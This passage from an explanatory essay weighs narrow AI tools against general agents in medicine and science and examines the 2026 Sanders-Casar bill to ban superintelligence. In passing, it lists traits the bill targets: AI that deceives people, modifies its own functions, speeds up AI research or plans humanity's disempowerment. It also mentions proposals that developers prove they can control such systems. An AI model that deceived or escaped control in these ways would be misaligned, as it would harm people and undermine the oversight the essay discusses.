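The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that a tool-only world would last, arguing that developers will keep turning tools into agents because agents work better. Recent projects offer some support for this. Ai and colleagues put a coding agent inside a search loop, and Isomorphic Labs combines its drug design models with agents.

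The leading weather models have remained narrow, probably because a forecaster only needs an accurate forecast. The pressure to turn tools into agents should be stronger in laboratory research, where somebody has to keep deciding what to try next. If Gwern is right about that pressure, a tool-only future would need a law to sustain it, however much the tools could achieve.

### Two conclusions from the same bottlenecks

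Javorsky concludes from the obstacles in medicine that superintelligence would add little. A critic could conclude from the same obstacles that better predictors are no longer enough, and that only agents able to run laboratories and trials would help. Which conclusion is right depends on what causes the delay in each case. Agents could contact hospitals or repeat a failed synthesis, but they could not shorten the wait to see how a slow disease progresses.

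The table gives a rough assessment for medicine. The entries for agents are the most speculative, because nobody has tested them at scale.

| Obstacle | What a narrow tool could do | What an agent might add | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data on patients | Get more from existing scans and records | Organise collection across many hospitals | Years of follow-up |
| Animal tests that mislead | Predict harm from known compounds | Design and run better laboratory tests | Some testing in people |
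| Slow enrolment in trials | Find suitable patients in records | Contact clinics and handle paperwork | A limited number of patients |
| Unprofitable medicines | Lower manufacturing costs | Run more of the development process | The way health systems pay for drugs |

Javorsky's model for better data is UK Biobank, a project that has followed 500,000 people for more than 20 years. Agents might have run it with fewer staff, but it would have taken just as long because it tracks volunteers as they age.

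Antibiotics show how a financial obstacle can stop a drug that works. Patients take an antibiotic only briefly, and doctors hold new ones in reserve to prevent resistance. According to Javorsky, companies have abandoned some promising antibiotics, including AI-discovered ones, because sales would not justify the cost of approval. More intelligence of any kind would help only if it made development much cheaper. A government could also solve the problem by paying for the drug's availability instead of doses sold.

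Trial organisers could test part of this disagreement by randomly giving some hospitals an agent that recruits patients and does the paperwork, and others a narrow tool that only searches records. If enrolment were no faster with the agent, critics would have a weaker case that trials need general AI.

### What narrow tools owe to general AI

A ban on general AI could also make narrow tools worse if they depend on the same models, chips and people.

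Narrow tools vary widely in how much they depend on general-purpose models. AlphaFold2, AIFS and the software in the MASAI breast screening trial do their tasks without a general-purpose language model. AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini, but FunSearch worked without a general-purpose model, so a tool-only future would still have program search, though probably a weaker form. General-purpose models could also write the formal safety proofs that Aguirre wants for tools, so humanity might need some general AI to make its tools trustworthy.

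The effect of a tool-only future on chips is harder to judge. Aguirre expects tools to support an enormous industry even under limits on computing power, with companies making smaller systems better and more specialised. ECMWF trained AIFS in a few days, so a typical science tool would not need data centres built for superintelligence. But spending on general AI also funds the development of faster chips. Without it, chips might improve more slowly, although existing ones could become cheaper as demand fell. No study in this record measures either effect.

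On talent, the record partly supports both sides. Javorsky says that start-ups and universities, not large companies, are developing the cancer tools she finds most promising. Weather services and universities have also built excellent tools. Yet AlphaFold2, GraphCast, GNoME and AlphaEvolve all came from Google DeepMind, a company that set out to build general AI. That goal attracted researchers and money that a narrower project might not have had, but it can also draw them away from work on tools, and DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. A ban might therefore free skilled people to work on tools, or drive some of them and their investors out of AI.

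### Where a law could draw the line

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that shows how hard the legal line is to draw. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

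The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) gives the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

A test of breadth would leave most science tools alone. But the bill also forbids systems with any of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) gives the first as the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. The two tests could treat the same system differently:

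| System | Human-level across many fields? | A precursor trait? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | No | Probably not |
| AIFS weather model | No | No |
| Omnii-1, which designed viruses that kill bacteria | No | Possibly, if it could help design a biological weapon |
| AlphaEvolve | Not the search loop, but arguably Gemini | Possibly, because it speeds up AI training |
| Claude Fable 5 | Arguably | Probably, by the sponsors' account of today's models |

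AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which hardly seems a great acceleration, but a court might focus on the engineers' work that it automated. A narrow tool can therefore fall under the ban without resembling a general agent. The sponsors may want this for a tool that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it means the bill does not simply separate tools from agents.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. It cites a press release in which the sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers, two of the traits the bill lists. Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". That answers the fear of a total ban, but not the objection about today's general-purpose models. Scientists who write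 code or proofs with those models could lose access to them.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, objects to the act's permanent ban, though not necessarily to a temporary pause. He considers the ban too broad and expects it to leave the United States behind other countries. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure AI's abilities.

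Marcus prefers Aguirre's wording, which works more like a licence. It would let developers continue with narrow tools, and with systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build more capable general systems only after showing an independent authority that they can control those systems.

This wording would protect most of the tools in the scientific record and many broad assistants. It would still need a fixed definition of "current frontier", because a threshold that rose with each new model would allow increasingly powerful systems.
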